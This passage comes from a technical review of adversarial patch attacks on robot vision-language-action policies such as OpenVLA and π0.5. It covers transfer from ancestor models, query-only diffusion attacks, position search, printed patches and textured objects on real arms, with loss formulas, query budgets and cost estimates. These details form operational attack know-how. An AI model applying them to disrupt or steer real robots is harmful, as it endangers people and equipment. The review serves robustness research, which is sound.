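OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA all descend from Prismatic-7B, which anyone can download, so an attacker might not need access to a robot policy. The robot recordings used to train these policies are far fewer and less varied than the web images and text used to train Prismatic-7B, so much of the way it represents a scene may remain after further training, along with its weaknesses. A patch that causes errors in Prismatic-7B might then also cause errors in the policies built from it.

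But a patch depends on fine details of the weights, which robot training changes.

### EDPA, which needs only the encoders

Xu and colleagues published the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) in October 2025. It needs only the encoders that process the image and the instruction. Another team printed it for the trials on the PiPER arm. EDPA did more harm to π0 and π0.5 than UPA-RFAS did in the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

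EDPA maximises two losses. One is a contrastive loss like that of UPA-RFAS, except that it compares the tiles of a single image:

contrastive loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ⱼ)/τ) ]

Here pᵢ stands for the features of tile i in the original image, p′ⱼ for those of tile j in the patched image, and N for the number of tiles. The loss rises when a tile's original features match another position in the patched image at least as well as their own. The language model then gets a poor description of what is where.

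The other loss measures how far the patch changes the match between image and instruction:

alignment loss = average over i and j of | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ) |

The vector wⱼ represents word j of the instruction. If a tile showing a bowl has a similarity of 0.3 to the word "bowl" and the patch lowers it to 0.1, that pair contributes 0.2. Raising it to 0.5 would also contribute 0.2. (The paper swaps the headings of the two formulas.) The software brings the losses to a common scale, then weights the contrastive loss by 0.8 and the alignment loss by 0.2.

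The table shows failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites. In the last column, the attacker does not have the victim's fine-tuned weights and makes the patch on the victim's "base model".

| Victim | No patch | Random noise | EDPA, victim's own encoders | EDPA, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 75.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% | 23.9% |

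Xu and colleagues do not specify whether "base model" means the general robot policy before fine-tuning on LIBERO or the vision-language model beneath it. The robot policy seems more likely, because they describe an attacker who lacks the fine-tuned version. If so, the last column shows how one round of fine-tuning changes a patch's effect. The patch keeps about half of its advantage over noise on OpenVLA (28 of 53 points) and about a sixth on π0 (4.5 of 27).

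Changing the images used to make a patch matters much less than changing the weights. EDPA patches made with π0's own encoders and images from only the Spatial suite caused an average failure rate of 48% in the other three suites, compared with 52% for patches made with each suite's own images.

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have two cameras, and Xu and colleagues pasted a separate patch into each view, which one printed sheet could not reproduce. They noticed that EDPA patches come to resemble a robot arm, more clearly on OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT than on π0, although neither loss refers to arms. They suspect that the image encoders have overfitted to the arm, which appears in nearly every training image from a fixed camera.

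### An attack made entirely on the ancestor

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) gives the attacker even less to work with. The attacker knows which public vision-language model the victim policy was built from (its "ancestor") and has some public images with instructions, but has no access to any robot policy and does not know how the victim represents movements.

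The visual loss, which the attacker minimises, again compares tiles:

visual loss = average of log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ] + 2 · average of sᵢᵢ

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between tile i of the original image and tile j of the patched one. The first term is EDPA's contrastive loss with the sign reversed. This term doesn't change if every similarity falls by 0.4, because the ratio inside the logarithm stays the same. The second term still falls by 0.8, so the search keeps moving the features away from the originals.

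Pang and colleagues compute this loss after the projector, because the language model receives only the projector's output and some earlier damage may not get through the projector. They also average the loss over all 256 tiles. An unrotated patch of 50 by 50 pixels touches only 16 to 25 of them, so it has to disturb tiles elsewhere, which it can do because the encoders mix information between tiles.

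### Suppressing the evidence for an object

The semantic loss acts deeper in the model. A language model chooses its next word by scoring its final internal state against a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with a state from an earlier layer. Pang and colleagues apply it to the image tiles after the thirteenth layer of Prismatic's language model. A tile with a high score for "bowl" probably contributes evidence of a bowl in the scene.

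For each training image, the software selects words for an object, an attribute and a spatial relation, such as "bowl", "black" and "next to the plate". It gets them in advance by parsing the instruction and asking the ancestor to describe the image. It then adds up the evidence:

E = Σᵢ αᵢ · (average score of the selected words at tile i)

The weights αᵢ add up to 1 and are largest where the original image had the most evidence. They stay fixed, so the search concentrates on the tiles that matter and ignores the background. With E′ for the patched image, the attacker minimises

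semantic loss = softplus[ (E′ − E + 5) / 0.5 ] + softplus[ (E′ − E_low) / 0.5 ]

The softplus function, log(1 + exp(x)), is close to x when x is large and close to zero when x is very negative. If the original evidence is 12, the first term is about 10 when the patch changes nothing, 0.7 when the evidence falls to 7, and 0.02 when it falls to 5. This term therefore strongly rewards a reduction of about 5, but adds little reward for going further. The second term also pushes the evidence below E_low, the 10th percentile of E across the training images.

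Pang and colleagues call this "instruction-grounded" suppression, which overstates what the method can do. Prismatic processes the image tiles before the instruction, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the tile states cannot depend on what the user asked for. The instruction only determines which words the loss suppresses during training, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix. The finished patch is also the same for every task. It may weaken the evidence for bowls in general, but it cannot single out the bowl the user mentioned.

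### Combining the two losses

Combining the visual and semantic losses from the first step makes the attack less effective than using the visual loss alone. On OpenVLA's Spatial suite, the failure rate was 53.0% with both losses and 58.0% with only the visual loss. Pang and colleagues suggest that the two losses produce largely unrelated changes to the pixels, so the semantic loss interferes before the patch has stabilised.

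Their solution has two phases. For the first 300 of 3,500 rounds, the software uses only the visual loss. After that it adds the semantic loss at half weight, but only while the average similarity between original and patched tiles is at or below 0.45. Above that level, it uses the visual loss alone until the similarity comes back down. This raised the failure rate to 61.0%. With the delay alone, the rate was 57.2%, a difference that could be due to chance in 500 attempts.

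### Failure rates on OpenVLA and UniVLA

The patches in the table cover 5% of the image and appear at a new random position in each attempt. The search used LIBERO images and the public model each victim was built from, which was Prismatic-7B for the first two and PaliGemma for π0.5. "UPA-RFAS" in the table is a reduced version of the method, without the attention and semantic losses.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
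|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| Random noise | 51.0% | 32.5% | 5.4% |
| Plain grey | 51.9% | 25.7% | 5.6% |
| EDPA | 53.8% | 40.9% | Not reported |
| UPA-RFAS | 58.5% | 44.2% | 7.2% |
| Visual loss | 64.5% | 52.0% | 6.4% |
| Semantic loss | 58.6% | 43.5% | 7.8% |
| Both losses in two phases | 66.8% | 54.1% | 6.4% |

The combined attack raises the failure rate by 15.8 points more than random noise does on OpenVLA, and by 21.6 points more on UniVLA. These gaps are too large to be chance, so some of Prismatic's weaknesses survive in both policies. But a patch of random noise accounts for more than half of the attack's increase in each policy's failure rate, and a plain grey patch accounts for 58% of it on OpenVLA and 40% on UniVLA. Noise does far more harm here than in the experiments by Wang and colleagues or Fu and colleagues, probably because a patch in a random position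 sometimes covers the object or the gripper.

Adding the semantic loss to the visual loss improves the attack by only 2.3 points on OpenVLA and 2.1 on UniVLA. Either difference could be due to chance, but the combination also did better in both comparisons that used patches trained on BridgeData V2, by 2.4 and 4.9 points, so the semantic loss probably has a real but small effect.

The attack also works better with more varied training images. With the semantic loss alone, patches trained on LIBERO images made OpenVLA fail 58.6% of the time, compared with 60.8% for 500 images from BridgeData V2 and 63.1% for the full set of 6,000. BridgeData V2's real recordings show more kinds of objects, so training on them may produce a patch that suppresses evidence for objects in general.

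Pang and colleagues conclude that the attack is strongest on tasks that require precise localisation. On OpenVLA, it raised the failure rate by 27.2 points more than noise did in the Spatial suite, but by only 8.3 points more in Long. But noise alone had already caused 78.5% failure in OpenVLA's Long suite, so the attack could have added at most 21.5 points. UniVLA had more room to get worse, and its gap was 30.6 points in Long and 29.6 in Spatial. OpenVLA's small gap in Long is therefore due more to how fragile that policy already was than to the kind of task.

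The attack changed single commands only slightly more than noise did, but it led to many more failures. Pang and colleagues measured the distance d between OpenVLA's movements with and without a patch and reported exp(−d), which was 0.48 for the attack and 0.52 for noise. These values correspond to distances of about 0.73 and 0.65, so the attack moved the average command only 12% further than noise did. In the same suite, the failure rate was 61.0% with the attack and 33.8% with noise. Perhaps the attack pushes the arm in a more consistent direction, so that its errors add up over many steps while those from noise partly cancel, but the average distance cannot confirm this because it doesn't measure direction.

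### When the attacker uses the wrong ancestor

To test whether ancestry matters, Pang and colleagues made patches on three public models and tried them all on OpenVLA.

| Model used to make the patch | What it shares with OpenVLA | Task failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | Both image encoders and the language model | 66.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | The Llama 2 language model | 56.2% |
| PaliGemma | A SigLIP image encoder | 51.3% |
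| None (random noise) | | 51.0% |

With PaliGemma, the optimised pattern had no advantage over noise. OpenVLA and PaliGemma both use a SigLIP encoder, so sharing an encoder design is evidently not enough for the attack to transfer. With LLaVA, the pattern beat noise by about five points, a third of the advantage with Prismatic, which suggests that sharing a language model helps a little. The LLaVA result is weaker evidence that the image encoders matter most, because LLaVA also differs from Prismatic in training and image resolution.

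An attacker must therefore know or guess which public model the policy was built from. This is easy for a published policy, because its documentation usually names the model. A company with a private policy could keep this information secret, which Pang and colleagues expect would greatly reduce the risk.

The results for π0.5 do not follow the same pattern. UADA patches made on OpenVLA, which has a different ancestor, caused failure rates of 12.3% when trained on LIBERO and 17.1% when trained on BridgeData V2. Both rates are higher than the rate for any patch made on π0.5's own ancestor. OpenVLA may be the better surrogate because it was trained on robot scenes and PaliGemma was not, or UADA may be a stronger attack.

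### Why the attack fails on π0.5

Pang and colleagues made six kinds of patch for π0.5, using three versions of their attack and two sets of training images. Failure rates ranged from 6.1% to 7.8%, compared with 5.4% for noise and 5.6% for plain grey. The patches may have had a slight effect, but it would be of no use to an attacker.

They suggest that either robot training rewrote the representations π0.5 inherited from PaliGemma, or its action head smooths out the disturbance as it refines a noisy trajectory. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations because OpenVLA and π0.5 differ in both respects. The policies also differ in their cameras, their training data and whether they receive readings from the robot's joints.

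π0.5 does not resist the patches by ignoring its cameras. When Shi and colleagues blocked the action head's access to the image features, π0.5 succeeded in at most 4% of attempts in any LIBERO suite.

### Evidence on rewritten representations

Robot training changes what these models represent, including OpenVLA, on which the ancestor attack still works. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic. They showed each model photographs of cups, bottles and knives, asked whether it could see the object, and plotted its internal representation of the object's name. The representations formed a separate cluster for each kind of object in Prismatic but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA. OpenVLA had also lost much of Prismatic's ability to recognise things such as traffic signs and weather symbols, though not colours.

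*Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhang and Bisk, 2026) reports a similar test on π0.5. The clusters stayed intact through general robot training and broke up only after standard fine-tuning on LIBERO. By this test, both victims had lost some of the structure of the public model each was built from. But such plots don't measure how much was lost, and they show the representations of words, while a patch acts first on image tiles.

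Shi and colleagues also measured the image representations, using centred kernel alignment, which compares how two versions of a model arrange the same set of examples. Across the stages of training, π0.5 changed mainly in its text representations, and OpenVLA mainly in its image and combined image-text representations. If changes to the image features stopped the attack, OpenVLA should be the harder target. But the measurements are averages over whole images, which could hide changes in individual tiles, and Shi and colleagues warn against reading much into the absolute values.

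*VLM4VLA* (2026) reports that freezing the image encoder of a PaliGemma-based policy cut its score on a simulated benchmark from 55.25 to 13.25, while two policies built from other models lost 21 to 24 points. PaliGemma's image features apparently have to change a good deal before they are useful to a robot. By contrast, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning π0-FAST on a set of real-robot recordings mostly affected the parts of its language model that promote action tokens, with only a modest effect on ordinary words. But π0-FAST had already been trained on robot data, so that comparison doesn't measure how the earlier training changed PaliGemma.

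The training method may also have protected the features π0.5 inherited. Zhang and Bisk note that its developers used knowledge insulation. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that this method keeps the new action head from altering the vision-language model during training, although that model still changes as it learns to predict action tokens.

EDPA provides the most direct evidence for the rewriting explanation. Its patches beat noise by 27 points when made with π0's own encoders, but by only 4.5 when made with the base model's. The victim and its action head were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the weights used to make the patch. Like π0.5, π0 is built on PaliGemma, so a similar difference could well appear with π0.5.

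### Evidence on the action head

The smoothing explanation is weaker. π0 and π0.5 produce a movement in ten steps, each of which has the form

A_next = A + (1/10) · v(A, image)

A is the current version of the movement, which starts as random noise, and v is the correction the model computes. The steps remove the randomness of the starting point but not an error caused by the patched image, because the same image influences every correction. If the patch shifts each correction by the same amount e, the ten errors add up to 10 · e/10 = e. Errors would largely cancel only if their directions were unrelated, and the total would then be about a third of e.

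In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) tested this by introducing a patch at a single step and using clean images for the rest. The error from an early step shrank at first, as the smoothing explanation predicts, but then grew about threefold before the end. With full access to π0.5's weights, they also made a patch that caused the model to fail almost every task. The action head therefore offers no general protection, although it might still weaken the smaller disturbances that remain after a transfer.

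Xu and colleagues' results fit this. π0 has the same kind of action head as π0.5, and EDPA still raised π0's failure rate to 46.1%.

### Resistance to patches made on π0.5 itself

Tae and Lee also ran EDPA directly on π0 and π0.5, with each patch covering the gripper in the wrist camera's view. Their results work out to a failure rate of about 29% for π0, with large differences between random seeds, and only 4% for π0.5. A noise patch of the same size made π0.5 fail about 9% of the time. Rewritten representations cannot explain why the attack failed on π0.5, because the attacker had that policy's own encoders. The type of action head cannot explain it either, because both policies use the same type.

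Something else about π0.5 must therefore help, at least against this attack. Its broader training data may be one reason. Xu and colleagues had already suggested that π0 is more robust because it was trained on more varied camera views. Noise and grey patches also reduce π0.5's performance only slightly, which suggests that it still works well when part of the view is missing.

π0.5 was less resistant in Liu and colleagues' comparison, where EDPA patches in both camera views harmed it far more than noise did, even though the patches were made on OpenVLA-OFT. This may be because the main camera is the more vulnerable one, or because Tae and Lee's version of EDPA was poorly tuned for π0.5.

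Even a closely related policy was a poor surrogate. A patch that Tae and Lee made on π0 caused π0.5 to fail about 11% of the time, only two percentage points more than noise did. Their attack targets the action head's calculations, which may differ more between the two policies than the image features do.

Two further tests would help separate the explanations. The first would apply Pang and colleagues' visual loss to π0.5's own weights. If the resulting patch worked, the difference between π0.5 and PaliGemma would be the main obstacle. The second would try a patch made on PaliGemma against both π0 and π0-FAST, which are built from that model but have different action heads.

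### No test on a physical robot

Pang and colleagues did not test their attack on a physical robot. They trained some patches on real recordings, but every failure rate they report comes from LIBERO. The failure rates that Xu and colleagues report also come from LIBERO. The PiPER trials show that a printed EDPA patch can disrupt a real arm, but they did not include the attack by Pang and colleagues.

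Printing could easily erase that attack's advantage. Its training included rotation, shear, noise, and changes of up to 5% in brightness and contrast, but it did not vary the patch's size or account for printer colours. For π0.5, the attack also relied on two different patches, each visible to only one camera. On OpenVLA, the pattern beats noise by about 16 points before any of these losses. A real trial would therefore need several hundred attempts, with a printed control patch, to detect any remaining advantage.

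## Attacks that only query the policy

An attacker who knows neither a policy's weights nor the public model behind it may still be able to send the policy images and read the movements it returns. A company that keeps its weights secret could face this kind of attack if it lets customers run the policy or reach it over a network. DURA, short for "diffusion-based unrestricted robotic attack", suits an attacker with only this access. Han, Yao and colleagues presented it in *Hidden in Plain Sight* in August 2026, along with a white-box version that uses gradients.

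As in Wang and colleagues' targeted attack, the attacker picks a movement in advance, such as staying still. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and chosen movements, averaged over a batch of camera images from different attempts. Position errors have a weight of 1, rotation errors 0.5, and gripper command errors 0.2.

### Estimating a gradient from random samples

DURA searches with a diffusion model, a neural network that makes pictures by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. The model works on a latent, a compressed version of the picture that a decoder turns into pixels. The software starts with an ordinary picture, compresses it, adds noise up to the halfway point of the model's schedule, and then works back towards a clean picture. At each step it does the following:

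1. It mixes the current latent with 20% of the latent from the same point in an unattacked run, which keeps the patch close to a natural picture.
2. The diffusion model removes a little noise.
3. The software makes 2,048 random variations of the result, decodes each into a patch, pastes it into the camera images and asks the policy for its movements.
4. It shifts the latent towards the variations that brought the movements closer to the target.

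The size and direction of that shift come from an estimate of the gradient:

estimate = average over k of (lossₖ − b) · √α / √(1 − α) · εₖ

Here εₖ is the random noise in variation k, α sets the noise's strength, and b is a reference value such as the average loss. If b is 0.50, a variation with a loss of 0.40 contributes −0.10 times its noise to the estimate, apart from the constant factor. The software subtracts the estimate from the latent, so this variation moves the latent towards itself, while one with a loss of 0.65 moves it away.

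This approach was used on image classifiers before robot policies. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a similar estimate, called natural evolution strategies (NES), to make a classifier output a label they chose. The median attack took 11,550 queries per image when they could see every label's probability, 49,624 when they saw only the top label and its probability, and 2.7 million when they saw only the label.

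An attacker who queries OpenVLA doesn't see its probabilities. The output is more useful than a bare label because it is a number, so the attacker can measure how far the movement is from the target. But OpenVLA acts on its most probable bin, so the attacker learns nothing from a change to the patch that is too weak to change any bin.

### Why a diffusion model might need fewer queries

Random sampling becomes less efficient as the number of values to search grows. If the loss is roughly linear near the current patch, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is about

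√( K / (K + d) )

where K is the number of samples and d is the number of values. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values, so 2,048 samples give a similarity of about 0.46. If a compressed version had only 150 values, the same samples would give 0.97.

In *AutoZOOM*, Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) attacked image classifiers by searching a compressed space and using a decoder to expand each candidate to full size. They also estimated the gradient in a way that took fewer queries. Together, these changes cut queries by at least 93% compared with an earlier attack that probed individual pixel values. Enlarging a small image by simple interpolation also saved queries, but not as many as a trained decoder did.

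Han and colleagues don't state the size of their latent, so it is unclear whether DURA benefits in the same way. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model of this type, represents a 512-by-512-pixel picture with 16,384 values, more than twice as many as in a 50-pixel patch. At that size, 2,048 samples would give a similarity of only 0.33.

The advantage may instead come from how the patch is varied. Randomly changing a latent alters shapes and colours across the patch, which is more likely to affect the policy's output than independent noise in each pixel.

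A diffusion model can also make an attack less likely to succeed. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) describes a test in which each denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class. With eight queries per step, a search fooled the victim model in only 10 of 100 runs, while a method that changed the denoising process itself fooled it in 49. DURA uses 256 times as many samples per step and doesn't have to move a sample out of its original class, but its denoising steps, and the 20% it mixes in from the unattacked run, also pull the patch back towards an ordinary picture.

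### Failure rates in the simulator

Han and colleagues compared DURA with TMA-NES, their query-only version of Wang and colleagues' targeted attack. TMA-NES searches pixels directly. They gave both attacks the same number of queries. The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates in LIBERO.

| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
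| Ordinary picture | 27% | 38% | 26% | 67% | 39.5% |
| TMA-NES, trained in simulation | 43% | 36% | 30% | 60% | 42.3% |
| DURA, trained in simulation | 100% | 96% | 68% | 80% | 86.0% |
| TMA-NES, trained on real video | 41% | 35% | 28% | 53% | 39.3% |
| DURA, trained on real video | 97% | 70% | 76% | 74% | 79.3% |

The pixel search's patches did about as much harm as an ordinary picture, and less in the Object and Long suites. DURA's patch did 46.5 points more harm than the ordinary picture when trained in simulation and about 40 points more when trained on real video. For the patch trained in simulation, the gap ranged from 73 points in Spatial to 13 in Long. For the patch trained on real video, the gap in Long was only 7 points, which could easily be chance if each suite had 100 attempts, as the whole-number results suggest.

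TMA-NES is the only other query-only attack on OpenVLA in the comparison, and the team had to adapt it themselves because no such attack already existed. A better-tuned pixel search might have done more damage than TMA-NES did.

The real-video patches also had to transfer to the copies of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO, because the team made them by querying only the original model. An attacker who can query the original OpenVLA can also download it and use its gradients, and the white-box version of DURA caused 100% failure in every suite. The query-only results are therefore useful mainly for estimating the risk to policies whose weights are secret.

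On π0-FAST, DURA caused 100% failure in all four suites, compared with 31.3% for TMA-NES and 20.8% for an ordinary picture. Surprisingly, the newer policy was easier to attack than OpenVLA. One possible reason is that π0-FAST returns a whole sequence of movements for each image, so the attacker learns more from each query. DURA works on both policies, but the comparison does not test whether a DURA patch made on OpenVLA also works on π0-FAST.

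OpenVLA made the movement the team had chosen in 67.3% of steps with the query-only patch, 82.0% with the white-box patch and 25.0% with no patch. This suggests real control over the arm, more than Wang and colleagues' targeted attack seemed to have with some of its targets. But the comparison doesn't include the ordinary picture. If the target is to stay still, any patch that makes the arm pause will raise the rate, so some of the increase may not come from the optimised pattern.

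DURA's resistance to simple defences is less certain when the attacker can only query the policy. Failure rates stayed at 98% to 100% when the team added noise to the images or reduced the number of colours. Those figures probably come from the white-box version, because the query-only version averaged 86% on OpenVLA without any defence.

### How many queries a patch takes

DURA makes 100 updates with 2,048 queries each, or 204,800 queries per patch. At five queries per second, close to the speed of OpenVLA on a consumer graphics card, that takes 11.4 hours.

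The true number of predictions may be much higher. The method pastes each of the 2,048 variations into every image in the batch and averages the losses, so testing one variation takes one prediction per image. Han and colleagues give a batch size of 16 for their timing experiments. If that means 16 camera images per variation, making a patch takes about 3.3 million predictions, or 7.6 days.

| Variations per update | Variations per patch | Time with one image each | Time with 16 images each |
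|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 12,800 | 43 minutes | 11.4 hours |
| 512 | 51,200 | 2.8 hours | 1.9 days |
| 2,048 | 204,800 | 11.4 hours | 7.6 days |

The formula defines K as the number of variations, which supports the higher number of predictions. The paper's wording could also mean that 2,048 counts individual predictions, in which case each update tests only 128 variations on 16 images.

The failure rate rose with the query budget, from 49% at K = 128 to 100% at K = 2,048, while TMA-NES stayed between about 40% and 48%. These figures match the Spatial suite rather than the average, since Spatial is the only suite where the query-only attack made OpenVLA fail every time. An ordinary picture caused 27% failure there, so the patch made with the smallest budget added only about 22 points. The other suites would probably need more queries to reach similar rates, and even the full budget caused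 only 68% failure on the Goal suite.

Neither time nor money would necessarily stop an attacker. Running ten copies of the policy in parallel would reduce 7.6 days to about 18 hours. According to Ilyas and colleagues, a commercial image classifier in 2018 cost $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, 204,800 queries would cost about $490 and 3.3 million about $7,900, though a robot policy would probably cost more to run. A query limit would be a bigger obstacle, and so would an operator who noticed thousands of nearly identical images from one customer.

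### Moving an ordinary picture instead

An attacker can save effort by searching for a position rather than a pattern. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) placed ordinary images such as barcodes and QR codes on the simulated table in LIBERO and searched only for the two coordinates of their position. Their algorithm tries ten positions, moves its next guesses towards the most harmful ones, and repeats this 50 times. It scores each position by how far the robot's movements depart from normal, and adds a large bonus if the task fails.

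| Victim | No picture | Random positions | Position found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 33% | 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 21% | 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 14.3% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4% | 12% | 46% |

The search found positions where the picture's failure rate was roughly two to four times that of a randomly placed picture. It even worked on π0.5, which resisted most patches made on other models. The 71% for OpenVLA is not far below DURA's average of 86%, although the picture contains no optimised pattern. The two figures come from different set-ups, but they show how much placement matters. A control patch placed where it happens to do little harm may understate the damage an ordinary object could cause.

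The reduction in queries is smaller than it looks, because the attacker has to run a whole attempt to find out whether the task fails. If each attempt takes 200 commands, 500 attempts take 100,000 commands, about half of DURA's lower total.

The picture also has to go in roughly the right place. When Liu, Ruan and colleagues spread the positions ten times more widely around the best one, π0.5's failure rate in the Spatial suite fell from 75% to 17%. They also tried the attack on a real PiPER arm and describe jerky movements and failed tasks, but they report no failure rate for it in the main text.

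### What the attacker needs from the policy

DURA assumes that the attacker can submit any image and instruction and receive the predicted movements as numbers. A customer might have this access to a robot with encrypted weights, or to a policy that a company hosts online. Someone who can only stand near a robot and watch it lacks this access, and to test 204,800 patches they would have to show each one to the camera. The attacker also needs camera images that resemble the robot's surroundings, and for π0-FAST must also supply plausible readings from the robot's joints.

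Once the patch is finished, the attacker can print it and no longer needs the interface. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) assumes much deeper access. Its attacker intercepts the robot's camera feed while the robot works and replaces each image with a slightly altered one. The attack targets world-action models, robot policies that learn to predict how a scene will change as well as how to move. It makes 17 queries each time the robot plans its next movements, so the robot would have to plan about 12,000 times to reach the 204,800 queries for one DURA patch.

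In LIBERO, the attack raised one model's failure rate from 3.5% to 56.9%. Two other models failed 38.5% and 33.9% of the time under attack, but random noise of the same strength caused failure rates of 29.0% and 24.8%, so the search added only about nine points. With 32 test images per planning step instead of 16, the attack took about half a minute per step, far too long for a moving robot. Li and colleagues note that their code also collects many statistics, so a leaner version would be faster. They ran the attack only in simulation and don't claim that the changes, which cover the whole image, could be printed.

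An attacker might instead be able to change only the instruction. In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to make small edits to instructions in LIBERO. These edits raised the average failure rate of six policies from 6.1% to 26.7%. They tested the attack only in simulation and did not alter the camera images, so the result is not evidence about printed patches.

### The printed patch on a Franka arm

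Han and colleagues also printed a DURA patch and showed it to a real Franka arm with one fixed colour camera. The arm's task was to put a slice of bread in a basket, and it did so when there was no patch. It stopped when someone put the patch in view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. The team also reports that a patch made the arm move forward when it should not have.

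Switching the patch in and out is better evidence than a single failed attempt because the task, policy and scene stay the same. A policy that often fails by itself would be unlikely to stop and restart exactly when the patch is added and removed. The demonstration therefore makes it fairly clear that the patch, rather than an unrelated fault, stopped the arm.

The result on the real arm does not show that the pattern was responsible. A large object entering the view might also make a policy hesitate, especially if nothing similar appeared in its training data. The team tested a control patch in the simulator but reports no such test on the real arm.

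The paper gives no failure rate or number of trials for the Franka. It also does not specify which policy controlled the arm, how large the print was, or whether the team made the patch by querying the policy or by using its gradients. The last omission matters most here because the experiment may not have tested a query-only attack. According to the abstract, DURA "consistently outperforms existing methods" in simulation and the real world, but the account of the Franka test includes no comparison with another attack.

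DURA's patches may be easier to print than noisy ones, and they should lose less detail when software shrinks the camera image, because they have fewer sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. The white-box version also worked with small patches, causing 77% failure in the Spatial suite when the patch covered 2% of the image and 99% when it covered 5%. If a camera sees 1 m of table, a 2% patch would be about 14 cm wide. The team has not published the same measurements for the query-only version.

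### A textured ball

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report failure rates for a real robot in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*. They used a query-only search to design the surface of a 3 cm-radius ball, which looks much the same size from every side. They attacked π0 and RDT, a 1.2-billion-parameter policy that also generates movements by refining noise. Both policies controlled an Aloha robot, which has two arms and three cameras.

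The search minimises a loss with four parts:

total loss = 0.30 · path + 0.45 · failure + 0.20 · shaking + 0.05 · smoothness

The path term rewards moving the hand away from the route it takes without the ball, and counts later steps more heavily. The failure term rewards making a task fail that would otherwise succeed. The shaking term rewards sudden changes of direction, measured from 0 for a straight path to 2 for a complete reversal. The last term keeps the texture smooth enough to print. (As written in the paper, the path term and the main part of the failure term would reward the opposite, so each is presumably missing a minus sign.)

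The texture has 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 colour values. For each update, the software shifts every value slightly up or down at random and runs a complete simulated attempt. It then runs another with every shift reversed, and changes the texture according to which attempt had the lower loss. Each update takes only two attempts however many values there are, but testing one random direction gives very little information about how each value should change. With 500 updates for each combination of two policies and 13 tasks, the search would need 26,000 attempts with the ball in view. The search took about a week on one A100, a data-centre graphics card.

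Yang and colleagues say they used a query-only search because the gradients of such policies are inaccessible. The gradients are inaccessible only if the weights are secret, since Tae and Lee attacked π0.5 through its gradients. The search also needs the position of the robot's hand and the outcome of each task, so the attacker must run the policy through whole tasks in a simulator. DURA needs only the policy's response to individual images.

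The simulated rates below are averages of the results for the 13 tasks. "Hard" adds random lighting, materials and irrelevant objects. The real trials covered five of the tasks and used a 3D-printed ball.

| Victim and setting | No ball | Textured ball | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, simulated, easy | 40.5% | 72.8% | 32.3 points |
| RDT, simulated, hard | 66.8% | 98.0% | 31.2 points |
| π0, simulated, easy | 23.3% | 63.2% | 39.9 points |
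| π0, simulated, hard | 64.3% | 98.2% | 33.8 points |
| RDT, real robot | 56.8% | 82.4% | 25.6 points |
| π0, real robot | 39.8% | 71.6% | 31.8 points |

No test used a plain ball, but the weakest version of the attack in the simulator gives a rough idea of the effect a plain ball would have. In the easy setting, a ball with a texture optimised only for shaking raised the failure rate by 8.2 points for RDT and 11.6 for π0. The presence of a ball therefore probably explains less than a third of the simulated effect. The real trials offer no similar comparison, and a real ball could also cast shadows or block the arm.

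The ball did less harm when fewer cameras could see it. With one camera instead of three, the increase in the easy setting fell to 15.8 points for RDT and 18.6 for π0. Smaller and larger balls were also less effective. Yang and colleagues suggest that the larger ones often extended beyond the edge of the view as the arms moved.

The team calculates a "transfer rate" by dividing the attack's effect on the real robot by its effect in the easy simulation. RDT's success rate at grabbing a roller fell by 32 points on the real robot and 39 in the simulator, which gives a transfer rate of 82%. The average transfer rates are 81.4% for RDT and 82.2% for π0, which would mean that printing and filming the ball removed less than a fifth of its effect.

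But the results for individual tasks are suspiciously consistent, with all ten transfer rates between 79% and 84%, although the tasks range from pressing a stapler to picking up two bottles at once. The paper does not report how many attempts the team ran on the real robot. If it ran 100 per condition, chance alone would typically shift each rate by 13 to 26 percentage points, and agreement this close would normally require thousands of attempts per task. Until the team publishes that number, or another team repeats the trials with a plain ball as a control, the figure of about 82% is weak evidence of how well such attacks work outside the simulator.

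## Patches fixed in the workspace or on the gripper

An attacker can put a printed patch in the workspace or on the gripper. Laying it on the table doesn't require touching the robot, but the arm may pass in front of it, and it leaves the wrist camera's view when the hand moves away. A patch stuck to the gripper stays in the same part of that camera's view throughout the task, but someone has to touch the robot to attach it.

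### The same patch in four places

*One Patch, Many Policies* measured the effect of position directly, keeping the patch's pattern and size the same. The simulated 25 cm sheet lay either under an object the robot had to handle or at one of three fixed points on the tabletop (lower left, centre or lower right in the main camera's view). The table gives failure rates in LIBERO for one of the study's two patches, with 400 attempts per entry. The last column gives the rate for whichever fixed point caused the most failures.

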